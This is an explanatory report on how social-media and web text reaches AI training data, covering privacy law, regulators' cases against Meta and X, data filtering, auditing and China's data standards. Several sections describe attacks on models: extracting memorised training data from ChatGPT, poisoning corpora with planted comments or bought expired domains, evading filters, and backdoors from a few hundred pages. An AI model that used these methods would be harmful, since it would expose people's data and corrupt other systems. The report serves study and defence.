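Before announcing its deal with OpenAI, Reddit told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total. They run for two to three years, so the earliest may already be up for renewal. There is less evidence about China. Table.Media's *AI* (2024), an article by the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that Tencent and ByteDance can rely on data from their own networks, while smaller firms struggle to find enough text. It gives no figures for how many posts either company has used. Owning a network is a particular advantage for Chinese text because, according to the article, Chinese makes up only 5.2% of Common Crawl.

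In October 2026 Meta also published new terms for business and creator accounts that would let it crawl websites outside its own platforms if they were "associated with" a business's products. According to the National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, the terms didn't cover personal profiles, and a business that objected could only stop using Meta's products commercially. Many reputable news publishers block AI crawlers, but under these terms a publisher with a Facebook page would have given Meta permission to crawl its site. After complaints, Meta removed the word "train" from the permitted uses but kept "develop" and "improve". The Rio Times' *What Meta’s New Terms Actually Say* reports that courts in Oslo and São Paulo suspended the terms for the publishers' groups that had sued. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reports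 that Meta had paused the terms by November 5.

### Opting in, opting out and "legitimate interest"

An opt-in rule lets a company use someone's posts only after that person agrees, while an opt-out rule lets it use them until the person objects. Far more posts are available under an opt-out rule because many people never hear of the setting or never get round to changing it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't always require opt-in. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, writes that the law requires explicit consent, but consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. Meta relies on another, "legitimate interest", which has three conditions:

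1. The company must have a lawful, real and clearly described interest, which can be commercial.
2. It must need the data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Companies weigh these conditions in a document called a legitimate interests assessment. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) notes that the third condition is especially important when the person is a child. The commission is Ireland's privacy regulator, and it leads EU supervision of Meta and X because both have their European headquarters there.

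Users in the EU and UK can tell Meta not to use their public information for AI. When Cole looked at Meta's privacy settings from an American location, the option did not appear. Even in Europe, an objection covers only future use. In *AI hot mess* (2025), a critical account, the German law professor Pesch describes the objection form as so well hidden that media outlets published guides to finding it. She also acknowledges that Meta, by announcing its plans and offering the form, gave users more control than its rivals had.

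### Why a German court let Meta go ahead

Meta planned to start training on European posts in June 2024 but postponed this after regulators and privacy groups objected. When it announced a new start date of May 27, 2025, a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent ban. The court refused on May 23, and Meta began training as planned.

The court accepted that Meta's wish to build an assistant adapted to regional customs met the first condition. On the second, the consumer organisation suggested using anonymised or synthetic data, or training only on users' conversations with Meta's AI. The court found it more likely than not that these would work less well, which is the standard of proof in an urgent case. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) stresses in its summary that the judgment gives other companies no "free pass", since each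 must make its own case.

The third condition was the hardest. The court reasoned that the posts were already public and that Meta would remove direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. It then distinguished between groups of people.

| Whose information | Could they have expected AI training? | How they could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted about themselves from June 26, 2024 | Yes, Meta had announced its plans | Object, or make the posts private |
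| People who posted about themselves earlier | Not shown | Object, or make the posts private |
| People who appear in someone else's posts | Not shown | They can't, unless the account holder acts |

The court allowed training on all three groups' information, but its reasons are weakest for the last group. Schools, nurseries and companies can't object on behalf of their accounts, so a child in a nursery's public photograph depends on the nursery to take the picture down. The court thought the harm to such people would probably be small.

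The GDPR gives stronger protection to sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. The court held that people who publish such facts about themselves have given up that protection. For facts about others, it held that the ban on using such data applies only once the person concerned asks for the facts to be removed. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges were not entirely sure of this and said the question might have to go to the European Court of Justice in a full trial.

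Pesch criticises the evidence as well as the reasoning. She cites two people who attended the hearing, one on the consumer organisation's side, and reports that the court relied on informal statements by a Meta manager and gave too much weight to a one-page press release the Irish regulator had issued the night before. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told the court that he would move to stop Meta in Germany, but dropped the plan after the ruling. Pesch's strongest point is that judges in an urgent case have little time to test a company's account of its own technology.

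The ruling is final in the urgent proceedings, but a full trial remains possible, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. In August 2025, a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a second case, brought by a Dutch foundation, for lack of urgency. It did not decide whether the training was lawful, so neither case settles the law for Europe.

### The Irish regulator and Grok

X trained Grok on EU users' posts from May 7 to August 1, 2024, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. The Irish regulator took X to court, and X suspended the practice, then agreed to stop permanently. X had let users opt out since May, according to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that X also deleted the data it had already processed.

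In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used EU users' public posts to train the Grok models. It can fine a company up to 4% of its global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025). It doesn't appear to have published a decision as of early December 2026. A second inquiry, which the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in February, is about sexualised images made with Grok, not the data used to train it.

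The newest dispute is about people who never used the AI. In late October 2026, X's agent, Grok Bot, began collecting "third-party data", such as holiday photos that someone sends to a friend who uses the agent. X stopped training on this data at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. The commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, reports that several companies had planned to train on private messages that their agents could read but have now promised not to. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR, but has mostly relied on objections and safeguards for public posts.

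### Can a model expose someone's post?

A model exposes a post when it has memorised the text and someone gives it a prompt that brings the text out. The chance that it reproduces a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of each token:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If a post has 30 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the model will reproduce the post about once in a billion attempts. If repetition in the training data has raised each probability to 95%, it will reproduce the post about once in five attempts. An attacker who already knows the opening words, or a person's name and town, can supply them and ask for the rest.

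Researchers have extracted training data from real models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2 and checked 1,800 suspicious passages. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including 46 that named individuals outside news stories and 32 with contact details. Another 12 were tweets by Donald Trump or quotations from him, which many websites reprint. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries telling ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, from which they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

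Pesch notes that by 2025 researchers had also extracted text from GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude, but she cautions that most results don't carry over from one model to another. The studies include only the text that an attack recovered, so they can't be used to estimate what share of social media posts a model could recite. The Cologne court considered it unlikely that a model would reproduce information that appeared only once in its training data, and experiments by Wei and colleagues on repeated text broadly support this. A post that goes viral or is quoted in newspapers is at far greater risk of being reproduced than a comment seen by a few friends.

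Removing names from posts does not always hide who wrote them. A post by "the only vet in the village" identifies its writer without a name, and both sides in the Cologne case agreed that Meta's measures did not make the data fully anonymous. A model can also combine a real person's name with invented facts. Pesch thinks this should worry people more than accurate recall, and it is hard to tell the two apart without the training data.

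Deleting a post doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave deleted data out of future training, so the information would gradually fade. This is consistent with the fading that Wei and colleagues saw in much smaller models. Nobody outside the company can check how far a particular post has faded. Models that Meta has already released for download would keep whatever they had learned.

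A person who suspects that a company trained AI on their posts may be unable to prove it. In a US lawsuit over Facebook and Instagram users' facial data, Meta argues that the plaintiffs can't show that it trained on their specific photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. As with propaganda, a model's failure to reproduce a photo or post wouldn't prove that the model wasn't trained on it.

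### A few people write most of the posts

Even if every user agreed to AI training, their posts would be a poor sample of public opinion. In *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (2021), the Pew Research Center found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults. About 23% of American adults used Twitter at the time, so roughly 6% of adults wrote nearly all of those tweets. Pew's earlier research found that Twitter users were younger, more educated and more likely to be Democrats than the public as a whole. These figures predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company, which has probably changed the political makeup of its users more than it has changed the gap between heavy and light posters.

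Suppose 60% of the most active quarter of users support a policy, compared with 40% of everyone else on the platform. Only 45% of users support it overall, but if people post about it as unevenly as they post in general, supporters write 59% of the posts. A model that treated posts as votes would show a majority in favour when the majority is against. Its results would also leave out people who aren't on the platform, and might wrongly rank the subjects that heavy posters argue about as the ones that matter most to the public.

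China censors its social networks, so posts from them would show which opinions people can safely publish, and a developer couldn't find the missing opinions by collecting more posts. Sinolytics cites an Alibaba paper that found little diversity in the values expressed in Chinese training data, and notes that party ideology prevails in the press and the public sphere.

Opt-outs skew the data further, since people who object to AI training may differ from those who don't. For example, artists and small businesses have been among the angriest about Meta's plans, and if many of them opt out, a model will learn less from them.

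### When a "citizen" is a foreign operator

If a foreign operator opens an account, claims to live in Ohio and complains about petrol prices, the posts will look domestic to a developer. They have no state broadcaster's web address to block, and the platform may record them as coming from an American user. A company that trains on German posts to learn about German customs will also learn from anyone who convincingly pretends to be German. The Social Design Agency's leaked plans included placing messages on social media. Even openly published state text is hard to trace once it spreads. Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the documents matching such text came from known government or news sites.

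In November 2025 X began showing the country where an account is based. Users and journalists soon found popular accounts that presented themselves as patriotic Americans but were labeled as based in eastern Europe, Nigeria or Bangladesh. The reports are good evidence that foreigners pose as Americans on X, but weaker evidence of state operations. X pays some popular accounts a share of its revenue, so people can make money by imitating American partisans without government help. X also warned that travel could make a label wrong, and a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, can make it wrong too. The labels could also miss a careful state operator, who has more reason than a hobbyist to hide.

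There is no reliable estimate of the share of posts that come from foreigners posing as citizens. The best-known figures cover spam accounts and bots instead. Twitter long maintained that fewer than 5% of its daily users were false or spam accounts, while *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol et al., 2017) estimated that 9% to 15% of its active English-language accounts were bots. Bot counts can include honest automated accounts, such as weather services, and they exclude paid operators who type every post by hand.

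The number of fake accounts is also a poor guide to how much text they write. If 5% of accounts were fake and each posted ten times as often as a real one, the fake accounts would write 34% of the posts. Removing duplicates would reduce that share only if the fake accounts kept pasting the same message.

Privacy rules can slightly increase the share of fake posts in training data. If 30% of genuine users opted out and no fake accounts did, a 5% share would rise to 7%. A developer that strips account names from its training files to protect privacy may also be unable to find an account's posts when the platform later exposes the account as fake.

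No published study appears to have traced posts from fake domestic accounts into a commercial model's training data, or measured their effect on its answers. The experiments with X and 4chan posts didn't separate genuine users from impostors. Researchers could search an open corpus for posts from accounts that platforms have already exposed as fake, but a match wouldn't show that the posts had changed any model's answers.

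## Can anyone check a training set of billions of pages?

People can read a random sample of the pages, and software can test every page against fixed rules. A sample gives a good estimate of how often common content appears, and software can find pages from known sites or with known wording. Neither method is likely to find a few hundred planted pages that nobody knows to look for. The rules that developers have published mostly test how a page is written, so fluent propaganda passes them.

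### What FineWeb's filters remove

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers at the AI company Hugging Face turned 96 Common Crawl releases into 15 trillion tokens of English text. They published every step of their filtering. The last two columns of the table are inferences from their filtering rules.

| Step | Rule | Would remove | Would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
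| Blocked addresses | Drop sites on a list of adult sites | Pornography | RT, the Pravda network, forums |
| Text extraction | Keep only a page's main text | Menus, articles that load through JavaScript | Ordinary articles, many comments |
| Language | Keep pages that score at least 0.65 for English | Propaganda in Russian, some posts that mix languages | The same propaganda in English |
| Quality rules | Drop pages with too much repetition or mostly very short or unpunctuated lines | Threads of one-line replies, lists of slogans | News articles, long posts |
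| Deduplication | Keep one of any group of near-identical pages in each release | Word-for-word copies | Rewritten versions |
| Personal data | Mask email and public IP addresses | Some contact details | Names, opinions and claims |

A fluent article that falsely accuses a foreign-owned mine of polluting a village's water would pass every step, while a villager's true account of pollution might be dropped if it appeared in a thread of short replies. One rule drops any page where at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, and another drops any page where no more than 12% of the lines end in punctuation.

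Penedo and colleagues chose these rules by training small models on differently filtered text and keeping the filters that most improved scores on eight tests of knowledge and common sense. None of the tests measures whether a model repeats a government's false claims, so they would not have kept a filter that removed propaganda unless it also raised the scores.

Activists who object to AI companies collecting web text have shown how poorly such rules detect errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Human reviewers found errors in 66.5% of a sample of its code, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The researchers also tested tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop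 to each paragraph of tarpit text raised the share that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Some older filters relied on social media users' judgement. For GPT-2, OpenAI kept only pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. A handful of fake accounts could have supplied those votes.

### Why rewritten copies survive

FineWeb's deduplication compares runs of five consecutive words. Let *s* be the number of runs that two pages share, divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together. The software computes 112 short fingerprints of each page and sorts them into 14 groups of eight. Each fingerprint matches with probability *s*, and the software treats the pages as duplicates if all eight match in any group. The chance of this is

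1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

Suppose a publisher copies an article and replaces words at regular intervals. Each replacement spoils the five runs that contain the word.

| Words replaced | Similarity *s* | Chance that the software detects the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.60 | 21% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 0.2% |

The software also links copies through intermediate versions, which would catch some more of them, but a publisher can easily avoid this step by using a chatbot to reword each copy.

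Penedo and colleagues tried stricter deduplication, removing duplicates across all the releases at once, but the corpus shrank to 4 trillion tokens and the models barely improved. In the oldest releases, up to 90% of the text disappeared, and what remained contained more advertisements and keyword lists than what they had removed. They therefore removed duplicates only within each release, even though this leaves copies that recur across releases.

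### Planted comments

A foreign operator can plant text on other people's websites, because many sites let visitors post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how often such comments would reach a training corpus. The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies, and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3.

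| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 into the corpus. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. These estimates assume that the sites accept automated comments, but many have protections that aren't visible in the saved pages. Paid advertisements would work much less well, because their content doesn't appear in the text that Common Crawl's crawler saves.

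Poisoned text that gets past the filters may not have a lasting effect. The researchers trained models on data in which 0.1% of the text favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. A model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the planted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but only 2.6 points more often after post-training.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the researchers' test, this removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands survived. A rewriting model is likely to keep a false claim as part of the page's meaning, so rewriting protects better against odd triggers than against propaganda.

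### What a sample of 4,000 pages can find

Suppose that auditors read 4,000 pages chosen at random from a corpus of a billion, and that 250 of the billion are planted, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the largest poisoning experiment. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

The same sample is good at measuring common problems. If 5% of the corpus is bad, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

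1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 4,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

The size of the corpus hardly affects the margin of error, so a random sample of a few thousand pages is enough to estimate the share of spam in a billion pages or a trillion.

| What the auditors hope to find | Share of pages | Expected number in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 planted pages in a billion | 0.000025% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
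| 40,000 Pravda pages in a release of 2 billion | 0.002% | 0.08 | 8% |
| State media in FineWeb's 2025 English text | 0.19% | 7.6 | More than 99.9% |
| Bad content of any common kind | 5% | 200 | Practically 100% |

The auditors would need to read about 12 million pages to have a 95% chance of drawing one of the 250 planted pages. At a minute per page, that would take one person roughly 100 years of full-time work, and they would also have to recognise the page as planted.

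Auditors can find planted pages much more easily by narrowing the search to one subject. If only 10,000 pages in the corpus discuss a particular mine and 250 of them are planted, a sample of 400 of those pages would contain about ten planted ones. But auditors would first have to suspect that someone was spreading lies about the mine.

### What a 99% accurate classifier would flag

A classifier can go through the whole corpus, which human auditors can't do. Penedo and colleagues used one to rate the educational value of all 15 trillion tokens. This took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about four days on 60 of them, so computing power isn't the main obstacle.

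Suppose that a propaganda classifier catches 99% of planted pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among a billion pages it would flag

- 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 planted pages, and
- 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10 million other pages.

Only about one flagged page in 40,000 would be planted. For half of the flagged pages to be planted, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one ordinary page in 4 million.

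This makes the classifier nearly useless to an investigator trying to identify a campaign. A developer who only wants a clean corpus could delete all 10 million flagged pages and lose 1% of the text. Olmo 3's developers discarded almost 99% of the documents they started with, so losing a further 1% might seem trivial.

A filter would mistakenly remove some honest pages more often than others. A Ukrainian article that debunks the claim about American biolabs uses much of the same vocabulary as the Russian article that makes it, so a filter may remove both. Filtering reduces the planted share of the text on a subject only if it removes a larger fraction of the planted pages than of the honest ones. Suppose there are 250 planted pages and 1,000 honest ones. If the filter removes 30% of the planted pages and half of the honest ones, the planted share rises from 20% to 26%.

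A real classifier would probably catch fewer than 99% of planted pages, and even at 99%, an attacker who planted 25,000 pages would get 250 through. Developers can measure accuracy only on examples they already have, while attackers can run public filtering tools on their own text and reword it until it passes. Language models may not be good enough judges either. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six models to find errors in Poison Fountain's output, using the same criteria as the human reviewers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves.

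### Pages that change after someone checks them

Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the content afresh. The content may have changed by then, because the owner has edited the page or someone else has bought the domain. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten such datasets, mostly of images with captions, and found that many of the domains had expired. For at most $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset.

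The researchers bought several expired domains from each dataset and recorded who requested images from them. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only error messages. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack and found none.

Checksums solve this problem. A checksum is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the dataset's maintainer publishes a checksum for each item, the developer can recalculate it after downloading and discard whatever doesn't match. But harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the checksum. One 2018 dataset had 2.9 million images still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their originals, so strict checking would have discarded 62% of them. A checksum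 also can't show whether the original page was propaganda.

After the researchers' warnings, maintainers began publishing checksums for six of the datasets, and the most popular download tool gained an option to verify them. But three large datasets that came out after the paper's first version had no checksums.

Common Crawl is less exposed to this attack because it distributes the saved pages themselves and doesn't edit old files. Wikipedia also publishes saved copies, but Carlini and colleagues found that it saved articles in a predictable order. An attacker could insert a falsehood just before an article was saved, and it would stay in the saved copy after editors corrected the live page. They estimated that 22 of 35 other language editions were easier to poison this way than the English one. They suggested saving articles in random order, or waiting a day and applying trusted editors'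 corrections before release. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't record whether Wikipedia changed its procedure.

Carlini and colleagues offered only a tentative remedy for the wider web, which was to trust content that appears on many different sites. The Pravda network's operators already publish the same claims on about 150 sites, so this test could make their stories look better supported.

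A page can also show people and crawlers different content. Some website owners send AI crawlers to Poison Fountain while human visitors see the normal site, and propagandists could use the same method to show inspectors harmless pages. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, so developers can't remove its output by matching copies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain and two tarpits in Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026. They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb. The numbers are tiny, and all three sources belong to the tools' own developers, so these findings don't show that ordinary websites using the tools have had any effect.

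### What strict filters throw away

Developers have a reason to use stricter filters, because they can produce better models. Penedo and colleagues also released FineWeb-Edu, which keeps the pages that a classifier rates as useful for teaching schoolchildren. It holds 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A model trained on it scored 57% on a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for a model trained on FineWeb.

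The classifier also changed the kind of writing in the corpus. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting Reddit text, with a perplexity of 29.9 compared with 23.8 for the other model. It also did worse on tweets in African American English. This doesn't show that the classifier penalised the dialect itself, since tweets of any kind rarely resemble school lessons, but either way it removed most informal writing.

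FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages about history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. A polished state-run encyclopedia might therefore pass this filter more easily than a resident's complaint about local corruption. A quality filter could plausibly favour official accounts in this way, though nobody appears to have measured it.

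Filtering out state-controlled outlets by web address would remove little English text, since they supplied about 0.18% of FineWeb's pages in 2025. In some small languages the loss would be much larger. Based on the shares that Li and colleagues report, it would be about 10% of the Uyghur pages, 7% of the Serbian pages in Latin script and 6% of the Khmer pages. Those pages could include much of the edited prose in languages whose web text is often of low quality. Also removing pages on other sites that repeat official phrases would eliminate far more text, at least in Chinese.

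A developer could label such pages with their publisher instead of deleting them. FineWeb already stores each page's address and crawl date, so developers could add labels later, when a government or research group exposes a network. The model would then have a chance to learn who was making a claim, though it might not use that information when it answers.

### What developers disclose about screening for propaganda

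The clearest disclosure comes from Tilde, the Latvian company that removed anti-Ukrainian propaganda from its Russian training text. The published pipelines for Olmo 3 and FineWeb have no step that identifies state campaigns, though FineWeb's documentation warns that toxic and harmful pages remain.

Much less is public about the companies behind the most popular chatbots. According to DFRLab, Meta removes duplicates, filters its data and scores it for quality before training, but those steps don't show whether it looks for information operations. A company may well screen for them without disclosing it.

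DFRLab expects smaller developers to be less likely to apply rigorous controls. But Tilde, a small developer, applied an unusually specific one, probably because Russian propaganda is a serious concern for its customers in the Baltic states. Larger companies have more money for screening, but they serve users in many countries and would have to decide which governments' text counts as propaganda.

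One argument for keeping filters secret is that an attacker who knows exactly how they work can write text that passes them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* warns that open projects are easier targets for this reason. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from assessing the filters. A company could partly address both concerns by publishing the number of pages it removed in each language and a sample of those pages, but not the filters themselves.

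### Tracing an answer back to training text

When a model gives a suspicious answer, auditors can work backwards from it. The best-known tool for this is *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, which also made Olmo 3. It links a model's answers to trillions of tokens of training text.

The tool relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, the tool can find any phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes about 42 steps for 4 trillion tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the tool finds, for each word of the answer, the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the training corpus. The tool adjusts the ends of these runs so that they don't split words, then discards any run that lies inside a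 longer one. The auditor sees the remaining runs and the documents that contain them.

That paper's example is an answer about the singer Celine Dion, in which one match is the phrase "performing at a young age and gained". Hundreds of biographies could contain those words, so the match doesn't show which page the model learned from. A long, unusual match is much better evidence. If a chatbot described a mine in the same 30 words as a state news agency, the auditor would have a strong lead.

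Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace found the source of seven-token passages better than a rival method, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Each renamed variable broke the match into fragments that many documents shared. Reworded propaganda would probably cause the same problem, as would a model that rephrased a claim it had learned from several pages.

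Another option is full-text search, the subject of *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025). An auditor could search for every document that mentions both a particular mine and pollution, whatever the exact phrasing, and read the results. The search would show which pages the model could have learned from, but not which ones influenced the answer.

An older line of research tries to measure directly how training examples influence a model. *TRAK* (2023) tests "fact tracing", which means finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Researchers gave a model extra training on short abstracts and identified the facts it got right only afterwards. A tracing method succeeded if it retrieved the abstracts that expressed those facts. This task is far easier than finding the source of a political slant in billions of pages, because the abstracts were a small, known collection. A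 slant may also come from thousands of pages, each with a tiny effect.

All of these tools need access to the training data. Anyone can trace Olmo's answers to its training corpus because the corpus is public, but only OpenAI and Anthropic can search the text they used to train their own models.

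## How do governments regulate foreign and domestic training data?

China regulates training data more closely than the United States, the European Union or Ukraine. Its standards limit how much forbidden content a developer may accept from any one source, and they cover both foreign text and text written by Chinese users. American and European measures mostly concern deliberate attacks, developers' disclosure of their data sources, or restrictions on particular outlets. Ukraine is building its own model.

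### What Chinese developers must remove

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. It mainly concerns chatbots and similar services that can shape public opinion. It is formally a recommended standard, but it is meant to support the registration that these services must complete with the authorities. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

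Developers have to check their data for "illegal and unhealthy information" at three points:

1. Before collecting from a source, they test a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, they may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, they sample the data from each source again, and may not train on any source above 5%.
3. They then filter all the data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human checks.

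An appendix describes how an assessor can check the work.

| Check | What the assessor examines | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | At least 10% of the developer's records of its source tests | No source above 5% collected or used |
| Human check | At least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Automated check | At least 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

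The keyword list for these checks should have at least 10,000 entries, and developers should update it at least once a week.

The checks are better at catching common problems than planted text. A corpus of a billion pages could contain 20 million bad pages and still pass the automated check. A human check of 4,000 pages would almost never include one of a few hundred planted pages. The automated check covers enough pages to almost certainly include some of them, but it would flag only what its keywords and classifiers recognise.

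The effect of the 5% limit also depends on what counts as one source, which can be a domain name, a data provider or a whole open dataset. If 30% of the pages on a website are forbidden, the site fails when the developer tests it by itself. But if it is one of 100 equally large sites in a dataset and the others are clean, only 0.3% of the dataset is forbidden. The dataset passes, and only the later filtering could remove the forbidden pages.

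### Which of the listed risks concern criticism of the state?

The standard lists 31 risks, and 29 of them count towards the 5% limit. Twenty-one of the 29 are mostly harms to individuals and businesses: nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The other eight come under "socialist core values", which covers both ordinary safety rules and political ones. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the wording.

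| Risk under "socialist core values" | Could it cover peaceful criticism of the state? |
|---|---|
| Inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system | Yes |
| Endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image | Yes |
| Inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | Yes |
| Promoting terrorism or extremism | Only if officials define extremism broadly |
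| Promoting ethnic hatred | Only if officials define hatred broadly |
| Promoting violence, obscenity or pornography | No |
| Spreading false and harmful information | Yes, if officials decide what is false |
| Anything else that the law prohibits | Depends on the law |

"Harming the national image" is the most clearly political item on the list, because the list makes no exception for true statements and an accurate report of a crackdown or famine could harm that image. The Chinese word *ānquán* in the standard's title means both safety and security, so it covers protecting both users and the state.

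A developer can't comply just by deleting everything political, because the test questions should include at least 500 that the model is supposed to answer, on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to learn about these subjects from text that passes the filters, much of which is likely to repeat official accounts. Waight and colleagues found that training on scripted Chinese news made a model's answers more favourable to the government. The standard could produce a similar slant without requiring anyone to train on state media.

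### Foreign text and the words of Chinese users

A developer who needs foreign data must "reasonably" combine it with domestic data, but the standard doesn't set a ratio. Under the assessment method, a developer passes by using no foreign data or by mixing the two in a reasonable proportion, so a corpus of purely foreign text apparently isn't acceptable.

The standard's Chinese term for "foreign" refers to everything outside the mainland, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University research centre that translated the document. A post by someone in Hong Kong therefore counts as foreign, although the Chinese government considers the city part of China.

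Developers must also have more than one source for each language. This could stop a single publisher from supplying all the text in a small language, but a developer could still satisfy the rule by using several outlets run by the same government. Developers may not collect pages that a site's robots.txt file puts off limits. Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so a Chinese developer who follows this rule would lose more of the reliable foreign news than of the unreliable.

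China's rules for personal data are stricter on paper than those that let Meta train on European users' posts. Chinese developers need a person's consent before training on personal information and separate consent for sensitive information. They must keep records of users' authorisation to train on what they typed. Users must be able to turn this off, and if the setting is in a menu, they should be able to reach it in no more than four clicks. In its introduction to a translation of the standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

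A companion draft standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), covers training data in more detail and lists data poisoning among the risks. It would require developers to attach the web address to every item collected from a website, and a user identifier to text that came from a service's users. The user identifiers could help a developer remove a fake account's text, but would also let officials trace a remark to the person who made it. The government issued a final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy when it published its translation of the draft that November.

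### Censors need examples of forbidden speech

Censorship makes it harder to train the software that enforces it. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law describes what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem" in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. People who fear punishment censor themselves or write in code, so the state has fewer examples of dissent to train its software on. The software then becomes worse at recognising dissent, while users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms.

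For example, microphones at a military parade in September 2025 picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese users began joking about immortality, and the messaging app WeChat started deleting messages containing the word. There would have been little reason to put "immortality" on a list of banned words before that week, which helps explain why the standard calls for weekly updates.

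Law is writing about systems that censor posts, but a developer who has to clean a training corpus needs the same kind of classifier. Posts from X or Facebook, where people criticise the Chinese government openly, could supply the missing examples. But Law says that people there write differently from people on Chinese platforms, and that in academic simulations adding foreign data didn't make up for the bias in the domestic data. Hiring foreign workers to write examples doesn't solve the problem either, because they may not understand the slang. Human censors therefore still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Law is a prominent dissident with a stake in the subject, and he gives no error rates for the systems.

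He also advises Chinese people who use Western platforms to write plainly instead of in code, so that the state can't collect coded messages to train its software. Ordinary people are rarely asked to shape training data in this way.

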